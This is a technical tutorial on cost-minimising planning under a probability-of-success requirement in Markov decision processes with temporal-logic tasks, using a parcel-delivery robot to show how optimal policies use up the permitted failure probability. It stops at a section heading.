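# How policies use up a permitted failure probability when they minimise cost under temporal-logic requirements

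## Stating the task and the permitted failure probability

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. A robot's wheel may slip, for example, so a plan that usually works will sometimes fail. Engineers who build robots, run reservoirs or land spacecraft often require a plan to complete its task with at least a certain probability and, subject to that, to cost as little as possible. In robotics, they often write the task as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events follow one another in time. A program then searches for the lowest-cost plan that meets the probability requirement.

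A requirement to succeed with probability at least 0.98 permits failure with probability up to 0.02. Precautions usually add cost, so a policy that minimises cost tends to fail about as often as permitted, and in the situations where failure reduces cost the most.

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel and never fall down a stairwell. It has two routes. The long route costs 20 and never fails. The short route costs 10 whether or not the robot arrives, and the robot falls on it with probability 0.05. The permitted failure probability is 0.02. Always taking the short route would exceed this limit, while always taking the long route would cost twice as much and use none of the permitted failure probability.

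### States, actions and costs

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a cost for each action, and known probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The smallest MDP for the parcel robot has three states (start, delivered, fallen) and two actions at the start. One action costs 20 and leads to "delivered" with certainty. The other costs 10 and leads to "delivered" with probability 0.95 and to "fallen" with probability 0.05.

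A policy is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. The situation may include the past. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) let a policy depend on the entire history of the run and choose the next action at random. One fixed action per state is usually enough to minimise expected cost alone, but this no longer holds when failure is also limited. Guo and Zavlanos (2017) point out in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* that their planner needs random choices, partly because of the limit on risk.

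Under a fixed policy, the MDP produces random runs, each with a total cost. The policy's expected cost is the average of these totals, weighted by the probability of each run. The short route has an expected cost of exactly 10 because a fall and a delivery cost the same.

"Fallen" is a dead end, a state from which no policy can still complete the task. Much of the classical theory assumes there are no dead ends. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the standard model of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, some policy must reach the goal from every state with probability 1. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, argue that this assumption may not hold for a rover sent to Mars or a robot moving through a building with staircases. If every policy risks reaching a dead end, and the agent incurs a cost for each step it spends there, then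 every policy has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to choose between them.

The modeller must therefore decide how much cost a run adds after a failure. In the parcel robot example, the run stops at the fall, so its total cost stays at 10. Guo and Zavlanos minimise the average cost per step instead of the total, because their robots repeat the task forever and even successful runs would have infinite total cost.

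### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". As the robot moves, the set of true propositions changes, and the run leaves behind a sequence of such sets. An LTL formula sorts all possible sequences into those that satisfy it and those that do not. It combines propositions with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and operators for time, chiefly F (eventually) and G (always). Three short formulas show the range:

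- F delivered. At some moment the parcel arrives.
- G ¬fallen. At no moment is the robot at the bottom of the stairwell.
- GF charger. At every moment another visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot returns there again and again.

In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) combine patterns like these to describe an office robot that keeps returning to the kitchen and the charger and always stays within wifi range.

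The parcel task joins the first two formulas into φ = F delivered ∧ G ¬fallen. A similar formula, ¬fallen U delivered, where U means "until", rules out a fall only before delivery. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, call this kind of task reach-avoid. The parcel run ends at delivery, so the two formulas are equivalent here.

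Computer scientists call "always avoid" a safety property and "eventually reach" a liveness property. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe them as "bad things never happen" and "good things will eventually happen". The formulas also differ in whether a finite observation can show that they are true or false. A fall immediately makes G ¬fallen false, and a delivery immediately makes F delivered true. No finite observation can prove or disprove GF charger, because a robot that has always returned to the charger may stop, and one that has stayed away may start returning.

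A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, with no degrees in between. In one of the trajectories that Tumova and colleagues draw for their office robot, the robot briefly leaves wifi range, which violates "always stay in range" as fully as a whole day outside would. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for continuous signals, does have a graded measure, called robustness. For the wifi rule, robustness is the distance by which the robot stayed inside the range, or strayed beyond it, at its worst moment.

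Each run either satisfies the formula or fails it, so P(φ) = 0.98 means that on average 98 runs in 100 satisfy it, not that each run is 98% satisfactory. A robot that stops permanently one metre from the right door and a robot that falls down the stairs and breaks each count as one failure. An engineer who cares about the difference has to express it in the cost or in a second formula.

### The problem in one line

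With these parts in place, the problem is:

minimise E[cost] over all policies, subject to P(φ) ≥ p.

The expectation and the probability are both taken over complete runs under the chosen policy, calculated from the start. The requirement P(φ) ≥ p is the chance constraint, and the failure probability it permits, Δ = 1 − p, is the risk budget. For the parcel robot, p = 0.98 and Δ = 0.02. If even the most reliable policy fails with probability greater than Δ, the problem has no solution.

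Riccardi and colleagues pose the problem in this form for vehicles with continuous, nonlinear motion. In their example, a simplified car must reach a goal region while avoiding obstacles with probability at least 0.9, using as little control effort as possible. They note that an exact solution generally cannot be found for such systems, so they allow the computed policy to use more control effort than necessary but still require it to meet the 0.9 threshold.

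Notation varies between papers, and λ has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Riccardi and colleagues use λ for the success threshold. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (2014), Ono, Pavone and colleagues use λ for a penalty on failure and Δ for the risk budget. Guo and Zavlanos define risk as 1 − P(φ) and cap it at γ.

A planner with several requirements has to set either one probability for meeting all of them together or a separate probability for each. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, call these joint and individual chance constraints. Individual constraints can give a much weaker guarantee for the requirements taken together. In an example from *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), an agent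 must reach each of its goals with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7. This guarantees a probability of only 0.5 for reaching a given goal without a collision, since 20% of runs may miss the goal and a different 30% may collide. The parcel robot has a joint constraint, so a fall and a parcel that never arrives both count toward the same permitted failure probability of 0.02.

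All these probabilities are defined in the model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that a proof about the model is not a proof about the actual system. If the real stairs are more slippery than they are in the MDP, a policy's failure probability can be within Δ in the model but exceed it in the building.

### Why not maximise the probability of success?

Many planning methods set no threshold and instead maximise P(φ). According to Riccardi and colleagues, this is standard among techniques that replace a continuous system with a finite model, and it does not account for cost. For some tasks, it is close to the right aim. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where climbers who regard death as infinitely bad should first find the plans with the best chance of success, then compare costs only among those.

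Maximising P(φ) is a poor aim for delivering a parcel, because the planner accepts any cost for any gain in probability. It would send the robot by the long route even if that route cost 20,000 and the short one failed once in a million deliveries. It also ignores cost when policies tie, so given two routes that never fail, one at a cost of 20 and the other at 2,000, it may return either. Kolobov and colleagues use cost to break such ties, but their planner still accepts any cost for any gain in probability.

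When the task requires a policy to satisfy the specification with probability at least p, reliability beyond p has no added value, and policies that reach p are compared on cost alone. In experiments on existing benchmark problems, Riccardi and colleagues accepted a slightly lower guaranteed probability and obtained better control performance than methods that compute a single policy for reliability alone.

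### Why a failure penalty is not a limit

One could also add a penalty D to the cost of every failed run and minimise the expected total. This is natural when the cost of failure is known. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who holds an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost guarantee arrival. A regular flight with a layover is far cheaper, but a missed connection means missing the concert. The traveller would then lose only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the regular flight.

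A penalty for failure cannot fix the failure probability. Kolobov and colleagues show this with an MDP much like the parcel robot's. The first of two actions costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. The second costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the first action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so a planner that minimises expected cost may return a policy that fails half the time or one that never fails. Only the first action is optimal when D is slightly lower, and only the second when it is slightly higher. No value of D can therefore express a permitted failure probability of 0.1, because the policy's failure probability jumps from 0.5 to 0 as D passes 4.

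The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the other costs. If energy prices double and D stays the same, the cheapest policy may become riskier, although nobody has decided to accept more failures. With a limit of 0.02 on the failure probability, the permitted risk stays the same when prices change.

Ono and colleagues add a practical reason. The people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure, and a penalty on failure states is arbitrary by comparison. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by checking the probability of a safe landing against a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. With such a rule, nobody has to assign a penalty to losing a rover, but someone still has to choose the threshold, which can be as hard as choosing a penalty.

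### From heating oil to robots

Chance constraints come from the oil business. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how to schedule the production of heating oil when demand depends on the weather. In a 1972 retrospective, Charnes, Cooper and two later collaborators recalled that the first model for Standard Oil of New Jersey planned for the worst weather, treating it as an opponent in a game with a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would have made that impossible, and the company had already fallen short several times. The modellers therefore wanted to express a policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time". *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the general method, which searches for the best rules for making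 decisions in sequence under uncertainty.

Water engineers took up the idea in the 1970s. Nayak and Arora (1971), in *Optimal Capacities for a Multireservoir System Using the Linear Decision Rule*, had the management of each reservoir specify minimum and maximum releases, a minimum water level and some spare capacity, along with the highest acceptable probability of violating these requirements. Askew (1974), in *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint*, found that operating policies that maximise expected net benefit can carry a significant probability of system failure, and so added a fixed penalty for each failure. Askew (1974), in *Chance-constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, then used an iterative search to find the penalty that keeps failure within a given limit, so that the engineer has to choose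 only the limit.

Ono and colleagues applied the constraint to planetary landing. Their method computes a complete policy in advance, so a spacecraft with little computing power can look up its next action in a table. Their requirement is an "always" formula with a deadline, and the probability that the state stays within a permitted region at all N steps must be at least 1 − Δ.

Planners for temporal-logic tasks also came to use the same constraint, though they started from a stricter one. Early work minimised cost while allowing no failure to satisfy the formula, according to *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026). Guo and Zavlanos explicitly capped the risk of violating an LTL formula, which can include tasks that never end. Motion planning for continuous systems now uses the same kind of cap. In *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems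 with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the user chooses a tolerance δ. With δ = 0.0001, the planner looks for the lowest-cost controls that make the robot's trajectory satisfy its formula with probability at least 99.99%.

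## Computing the cheapest policy that meets the threshold

A chance constraint applies to whole runs, but an MDP gives probabilities for one step at a time. The standard method therefore adds to each state a record of progress on the formula. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches certain states, and a linear program finds the cheapest policy that reaches them with probability at least p.

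### Combining the formula with the MDP

An automaton provides the record of progress. It has a finite set of states, and at each step of the run it moves to a state that depends on its current state and on which propositions are true. The parcel task needs three states: "under way", "done" and "failed". A fall moves the automaton from "under way" to "failed", where it stays.

A task such as GF charger is never completed, so its automaton needs a rule about the long run. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, which exists for every LTL formula. The automaton has pairs (B, G) of sets of its states. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in B only finitely often and some state in G infinitely often. The parcel task needs only one pair, with B empty and G containing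 only "done".

The planner then combines the two models into a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, define its transition probabilities as follows:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L(s′) is the set of propositions true in s′, and δ is the automaton's transition function. The actions and costs are unchanged.

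In the product, the automaton state serves as the policy's memory. Svoreňová and her co-authors describe a robot that moves among ten locations, including a base and a job site. It must visit both infinitely often and do at least one job between visits to the base. The automaton has five states, so the product has 50. At one location, a policy they compute takes different actions depending on whether the robot has done a job since it last visited the base. No policy based only on location could do this, but in the product the policy takes one fixed action in each state.

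The product can be very large because, in the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Svoreňová and colleagues note, however, that many formulas give manageable automata in practice. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) uses a different type, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it only takes certain transitions infinitely often. This automaton has two deterministic parts, and a run may jump once from the first to the second. The planner treats the jump as an extra action and chooses when to take it.

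### Finding the states that guarantee success

An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each, in which the agent can stay forever and can reach any state from any other. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is called accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from B and at least one from G. Once inside an accepting component, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by staying there and visiting each of the component's states infinitely often.

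The planner finds these components one pair at a time. It deletes the product states in B, computes the largest end components of what remains and keeps those that contain a state from G. A product can have exponentially many end components, but the largest ones do not overlap, so each pair yields at most as many components as the product has states.

Etessami and colleagues then add an action that leads from each state where success is guaranteed to a new success state, which the run never leaves. Taking this action means committing to a policy that satisfies the formula from there on. The task is now to reach F, the set of success states, whatever the original formula was. In the parcel example, "delivered" can itself be the success state.

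The planner next checks whether any policy reaches F often enough. Let v(s) be the highest achievable probability of reaching F from product state s. It is the smallest non-negative solution of

v(s) = 1 for s in F, and v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every other s, summing over s′.

Value iteration finds v by setting it to 0 outside F and applying the second equation repeatedly until the values settle. If v at the initial state is below p, no policy meets the threshold and the procedure stops. The parcel robot meets the requirement with probability 1 on the long route and 0.95 on the short one, so v(start) = 1 and a threshold of 0.98 is achievable.

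### The linear program

For a single objective, a planner can compute the best action in each state by working backwards from the goal. With a limit on failure this no longer works directly, because the best action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere. A linear program handles all the states together. Its variables are the occupation measure y(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The planner first deletes every state from which F is unreachable, and a run that would have entered such a state ends there as a failure. Over the remaining states outside F, the program is:

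minimise Σ c(s, a) y(s, a), summing over s and a, subject to

1. Σₐ y(s, a) − Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) = α(s) for every s, where the second sum runs over s′ and a′
2. Σ P(g | s, a) y(s, a) ≥ p, summing over s, a and every g in F
3. y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first line is a flow equation. The expected number of departures from a state, minus the expected number of arrivals, must equal α(s), the probability that the run starts there. The second line is the chance constraint. Its left-hand side is the expected number of entries into F, which equals the probability of success because a run can enter F at most once. The objective sums the cost c(s, a) of each action, weighted by how often the policy takes it.

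The policy follows from the solution by division:

π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σ y(s, a′), summing over a′.

If the sum is zero, the policy never visits the state and any action will do.

For the parcel robot, the program has two variables, y(long) and y(short). It minimises 20 y(long) + 10 y(short) subject to y(long) + y(short) = 1 and y(long) + 0.95 y(short) ≥ 0.98. The solution is y(long) = 0.6 and y(short) = 0.4, so the robot takes the short route in 40% of runs. Its expected cost is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, and it fails with probability 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

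Etessami and colleagues prove that using more of the past than the product state records does not enlarge the set of achievable success probabilities. Their linear program has no costs, but *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) also covers minimising an expected cost subject to bounds on probabilities. Solving a linear program takes time polynomial in its size, so for a fixed formula the whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

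The program deletes dead ends, so any cost a run incurs after failing must be included in the cost of the action that leads to the dead end. The flow equations exclude policies that wait forever without succeeding or failing, because these would make some y(s, a) infinite. If the real agent can give up and wait at no cost, the modeller has to add a "give up" action that ends the run, or the program may miss the cheapest policy.

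### Several formulas with separate thresholds

The same program can handle several formulas. Etessami and colleagues build an automaton for each formula and add a success state for each combination of formulas that the agent can guarantee together. Each formula then has its own version of the second constraint, which counts entries into the success states whose combinations include that formula.

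In their smallest example, one state offers three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. Suppose the thresholds are 0.55 for target 1 and 0.25 for target 2. No single action meets both thresholds, but choosing the first or third with equal probability reaches the targets with probabilities of exactly 0.55 and 0.25.

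Computing every achievable combination of probabilities is harder than finding a policy for given thresholds. Etessami et al. construct MDPs in which the boundary of the achievable set has too many corners for any algorithm to list in polynomial time. An algorithm can approximate the boundary to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the inverse of the permitted error.

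### Searching for a penalty

Linear programs become slow on large models, and they handle deadlines badly because the model needs a separate copy of each state for each time step. Forejt and colleagues instead combine the objectives into a weighted sum, optimise it by value iteration and adjust the weights. On their benchmarks, this method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large.

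Ono and colleagues use the same principle for a single limit on failure. Their task is to stay within a permitted region for N steps. Let Iₖ be 1 if the state is outside the region at step k and 0 otherwise. They replace the chance constraint with a limit on a sum, E[I₁ + … + I_N] ≤ Δ, and then add a penalty λ to the cost of each step spent outside the region. For a fixed λ, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step:

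J_N(x) = g_N(x) + λ I_N(x)

Jₖ(x) = minᵤ { gₖ(x, u) + λ Iₖ(x) + E[Jₖ₊₁(x′)] }

Here gₖ is the cost at step k, u is the control and x′ is the next state. The penalty starts at step 1. A second backward pass, with the policy fixed and only the Iₖ counted, gives the policy's summed failure probability r(λ). Raising λ never increases r(λ), so a one-dimensional search can find the right penalty:

1. Solve with λ = 0. If r(0) ≤ Δ, return this policy, since the limit excludes nothing.
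2. Minimise the summed failure probability alone. If the minimum exceeds Δ, report that there is no solution.
3. Set λ_L = 0 and choose λ_U large enough that r(λ_U) ≤ Δ.
4. Pick a λ between the two, solve again and compute r(λ). If it equals Δ, return the policy. If it is below Δ, λ becomes the new λ_U, and if it is above Δ, the new λ_L.
5. Repeat step 4 until (λ_U − λ_L)(Δ − r(λ_U)) is below a chosen tolerance, then return the policy for λ_U.

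Picking the midpoint each time halves the interval, so 20 rounds shrink it by a factor of about a million. Ono and his co-authors use Brent's method, a root-finding algorithm that is at least as fast. They typically need 10 to 30 rounds, even for a Mars landing with four million states at each time step.

The final λ is the price of risk at the limit, and the method is a systematic version of Askew's search for a penalty in the 1970s. It also gives a bound on how far the returned policy is from optimal. If h(λ) is the expected cost of the policy for λ, without penalties, its cost exceeds the optimum by at most the smaller of

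λ_U (Δ − r(λ_U)) and h(λ_U) − h(λ_L) − λ_L (r(λ_L) − Δ).

With a penalty λ for a fall, the parcel robot's short route costs 10 + 0.05λ and its long route costs 20, so the best route changes at λ = 200. Below 200, the robot takes the short route and fails with probability 0.05, which exceeds the threshold. Above 200, it takes the long route and never fails. The search converges to 200 and returns the long route, at a cost of 20. Both expressions in the bound equal 4, which is exactly the difference between this cost and the linear program's cost of 16.

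A planner can close this gap by choosing at random between the last two policies. It picks the policy for λ_L with probability

w = (Δ − r(λ_U)) / (r(λ_L) − r(λ_U)),

which here is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, as in the linear program. When both policies are optimal for the same λ, this mixture is the cheapest policy that meets the limit on the summed failure probability.

### When the sum equals the failure probability

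Replacing the failure probability with a sum is safe because of Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of A or B is at most the probability of A plus that of B. Applied to all N steps, it gives

P(failure) ≤ P(outside at step 1) + … + P(outside at step N) = E[I₁ + … + I_N].

Any policy that keeps the sum within Δ therefore keeps the failure probability within Δ too.

If the run ends at the first failure, at most one Iₖ can be 1, and the sum is exactly the probability of failure. If the run continues after a failure, the sum counts every step outside the region. Suppose a rover slides into a forbidden area with probability 0.01 and always spends three steps there. Its failure probability is 0.01, but the sum is 0.03. A planner with Δ = 0.02 would wrongly reject this policy. The error is much smaller when failures at different steps are independent. If failures at two steps are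 independent and each has probability 0.01, the sum is 0.02 and the true failure probability is 0.0199. Ono and colleagues cite a result that, under independence, the error is of the order of Δ².

The product construction removes the error even when the run continues after a failure. The automaton stays in "failed" once it enters, so a planner that adds λ only on entry counts each failed run once. For a task of staying within a region, this at most doubles the number of states, because each state needs a second copy for runs that have already failed.

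### Policies without random choices

A policy that makes random choices may be unacceptable in practice. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But with a single threshold, the linear program always has an optimal solution that randomises in at most one product state, because a corner solution has at most one more positive variable than there are visited states. Alternatively, the planner can choose at random between two deterministic policies before the run and follow the chosen one throughout.

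If even that is unacceptable, the problem becomes much harder. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard under a chance constraint and also under a limit on an expected cost, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The usual approach adds a binary variable b(s, a) to the linear program for each state and action, with the constraints

Σₐ b(s, a) ≤ 1 and y(s, a) ≤ M b(s, a),

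where M is larger than any expected number of visits. The policy can then use only one action in each state. The result is a mixed-integer program, which solvers handle by searching over the binary choices, possibly for a very long time.

Kalagarla and colleagues also use binary variables to ensure that two occupation measures come from the same policy. They maximise a discounted reward, in which a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, while requiring the formula to hold with probability 1. The reward depends on discounted visits and the formula on undiscounted ones, so each needs its own measure. For randomised policies, the same-policy condition is a nonlinear equation between ratios, but for deterministic policies it is enough that both measures are zero for every action whose binary variable is zero.

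Avoiding randomness can raise the cost considerably. The best deterministic policy for the parcel robot costs 20 instead of 16. If the short route failed with probability 0.0201 and the long route cost 20,000, a deterministic robot would have to take the long route every time, while a randomising one would take it in about 0.5% of runs, at an expected cost of about 109. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) points out that this gap has no upper limit.

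Near-optimal policies are easier to compute than optimal ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* proves that near-optimal deterministic policies can be computed in polynomial time under a limit on an expected cost, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. A limit on the failure probability has this form when each failed run has a cost of 1 and every other run has a cost of 0.

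### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known its state. A robot with a noisy position sensor doesn't know exactly where it is, and the usual model for this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. The policy depends on the belief or on the history of observations, and the number of possible beliefs or histories can be vast.

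This problem is hard even without a limit on failure. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers policies that choose actions based on the time step and the latest observation. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a policy with a value within a fixed fraction of the best.

RAO* (Santana and colleagues, 2016) searches the possible beliefs for the best deterministic policy whose execution risk, the probability of entering a forbidden state, is within a limit. It explores promising beliefs first and uses an optimistic estimate of the risk from those it has not explored. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, it converges to the best deterministic policy, but if it is stopped early, its policy can exceed the limit. In their example, where the limit is 2/3, RAO* explores part of the model and estimates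 a risk of 1/4 for its current policy, but every deterministic policy that takes the same action at that point has a risk of at least 3/4.

The RAMCP algorithm simulates many possible futures and stores those that meet the requirement, which in this case is a minimum payoff. Its upper bound on the risk starts at 1 and falls as the simulations find more successful futures. A linear program over the stored futures then gives the probability of choosing each possible next action, so RAMCP can also use randomised policies.

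### Costs for tasks that never end

When a task never ends and its total cost is infinite, the planner needs a different objective. Possible choices include:

- the long-run average cost per step
- the long-run average cost per cycle, such as the cost between two jobs, which Svoreňová and colleagues minimise
- the ratio of reward to cost, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, maximise
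- a discounted sum, in which early steps count most

Kalagarla and colleagues object that long-run averages can neglect the early part of a mission, since a finite initial cost does not affect an average over an infinite horizon. A discounted sum includes that cost but gives little weight to the distant future.

For the average cost per step, the variables x(s, a) are long-run fractions of time. The program minimises Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) subject to

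Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) = Σ x(s′, a′) for every s′, and Σ x(s, a) = 1,

with the first sum over s and a and the second over a′. These equations do not determine how likely the agent is to end up in each part of the model. Velasquez and colleagues show this with a chain that moves from its first state to one of two others, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and stays there. The equations permit any division of time between those two states.

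The planner therefore works in two stages. Svoreňová and her co-authors first compute the lowest average cost in each accepting component. They then treat this average as a one-time cost of entering the component and minimise the expected entry cost. They require success with probability 1, but when p is below 1, the program must also include an average cost for failed runs, which is zero if the robot has stopped permanently.

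A requirement to visit a place "infinitely often" sets no limit on the time between visits, so a policy can lower its average cost by visiting less often. In the example with the base and the job site, the robot must report to the base infinitely often while the planner minimises the average cost between jobs. That average is 50.5 if the robot reports after every job and would be 40.5 without reports. If the robot reports after every n-th job, the average is 40.5 + 10/n, which always falls as n increases, so no fixed n is optimal.

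To reach 40.5 exactly, the robot has to report less and less often. The optimal policy of Svoreňová and colleagues works in rounds. In round i, the robot reports once and then does at least 50i jobs at the lowest average cost, so in round 100 it does at least 5,000 jobs before the next report. It still reports infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. In general, a policy with finite memory cannot do this, because it would have to count an ever-growing number of jobs.

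In practice, the robot can end a round early, as soon as the round's average cost is within 2/i of the optimum. In five simulations of 100 rounds each, this rule reduced the number of jobs per round to a median of 14 and a mean of 130, with no upward trend. The average cost was 40.56.

Chen and colleagues avoid the growing gaps by accepting a slightly worse average. At each step, they use the most efficient policy with probability 1 − δ and, with probability δ, one that keeps visiting every state. A smaller δ brings the average closer to the optimum but makes the required visits rarer. For any fixed δ, the long-run frequency of these visits stays constant.

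If the frequency of visits matters, the modeller has to specify it. Velasquez and colleagues do so with lower and upper bounds on the long-run fraction of time spent in given states. Adding one constraint, Σₐ x(base, a) ≥ 0.05, to the linear program for average costs requires the robot to spend at least 5% of its steps at the base.

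## Checking how much of the permitted risk the policy uses

A policy that minimises cost fails with exactly the permitted probability if three conditions hold: the lowest-cost policy without the limit would exceed it, the planner may choose at random, and the planner calculates the failure probability exactly. The proof only requires that a planner can mix two policies. If any of the conditions does not hold, the policy may use none, some or all of the permitted probability.

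### Why the cheapest policy lies on the limit

Each policy can be drawn as a point, with its failure probability r on the horizontal axis and its expected cost C on the vertical axis. The parcel robot's long route is the point (0, 20) and its short route is (0.05, 10). Now suppose the planner draws a random number before the run and follows policy A with probability w and policy B otherwise. Failure probability and expected cost are both averages over runs, so the mixture has

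r = w r_A + (1 − w) r_B and C = w C_A + (1 − w) C_B.

As w goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two points. The set of achievable points therefore contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, so it is convex.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves this for tasks with a deadline, including those with continuous states and controls. Mixtures reach exactly the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. A point inside the hull may need a mixture of three policies, but every point on its edge lies on a line segment between two of the original points. The optimal policies lie on the edge, so each needs a mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

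The trade-off curve, the lower edge of this set, gives the lowest cost C*(Δ) of any policy that fails with probability at most Δ. The curve never rises as Δ grows, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. Because the set is convex, each further unit of permitted risk lowers the cost by at most as much as the one before. The curve therefore falls until it reaches the lowest cost achievable without a limit on failure probability, then stays flat.

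Let C_min be that lowest cost, and let r₀ be the smallest failure probability among the policies that achieve it. Suppose that r₀ is greater than Δ, so that the limit rules out all of these policies. Suppose also that some optimal policy under the limit fails with a probability r below Δ. Its cost C must be higher than C_min. The planner could then switch to the policy at (r₀, C_min) with probability

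w = (Δ − r) / (r₀ − r)

and keep the original policy otherwise. This mixture fails with probability exactly Δ, and it costs C − w(C − C_min), which is less than C. The original policy was therefore not optimal after all, and every optimal policy must fail with probability exactly Δ.

This argument holds however small the saving is. If the cheapest policy saves one cent but exceeds the risk limit, the optimal policy still uses all the permitted risk to save a fraction of that cent.

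### The price of risk

The same result follows from putting a penalty on failure. For a penalty λ ≥ 0, let q(λ) be the minimum over all policies of

E[cost] + λ(P(fail) − Δ).

A policy that meets the limit has a penalty term of zero or less, so q(λ) is never higher than the optimal cost C*. Schmid and colleagues prove that for mixed policies the best of these lower bounds is equal to C*, a property known as strong duality. If λ* is the penalty that gives the best bound, then for any optimal policy

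C* = q(λ*) ≤ C* + λ*(P(fail) − Δ) ≤ C*.

Both ends are the same number, so the term in the middle must vanish:

λ*(P(fail) − Δ) = 0.

This condition is called complementary slackness. Either λ* is zero and the limit does not raise the cost, or λ* is positive and the policy fails with probability exactly Δ.

λ* equals the steepness of the trade-off curve at Δ. Raising the permitted failure probability by a small amount ε lowers the expected cost by about λ*ε. Because the curve is convex, λ* never increases as Δ increases. In a finite MDP the curve is piecewise linear, so λ* is constant along each piece. At a corner, every value between the steepness of one piece and that of the next satisfies the condition.

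### The parcel robot solved

With a limit of 0.02, the robot in the linear program's solution takes the short route with probability 0.4, at a cost of 16, and fails with probability 0.02. For any limit Δ up to 0.05, the robot takes the short route as often as the limit allows, with probability Δ / 0.05 = 20Δ, at a cost of 20 − 200Δ. The short route saves 10 and adds 0.05 to the failure probability, so the price of risk is 10 / 0.05 = 200, and loosening the limit by 0.01 saves 2.

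The penalty calculation also gives the cost of the randomising robot. Here q(λ) = min(20, 10 + 0.05λ) − 0.02λ, which rises until λ = 200 and then falls, so its maximum is q(200) = 16.

| Limit Δ | Failure probability, randomising | Cost, randomising | Price of risk | Failure probability, deterministic | Cost, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 18 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 16 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
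| 0.04 | 0.04 | 12 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |

A robot that may not randomise must take the long route whenever the limit is below 0.05, and it then uses none of the permitted failure probability. Complementary slackness no longer holds. With Δ = 0.02, for example, the multiplier times the difference between the failure probability and the limit is 200 × (0 − 0.02) = −4 instead of 0.

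### Why one random choice is enough

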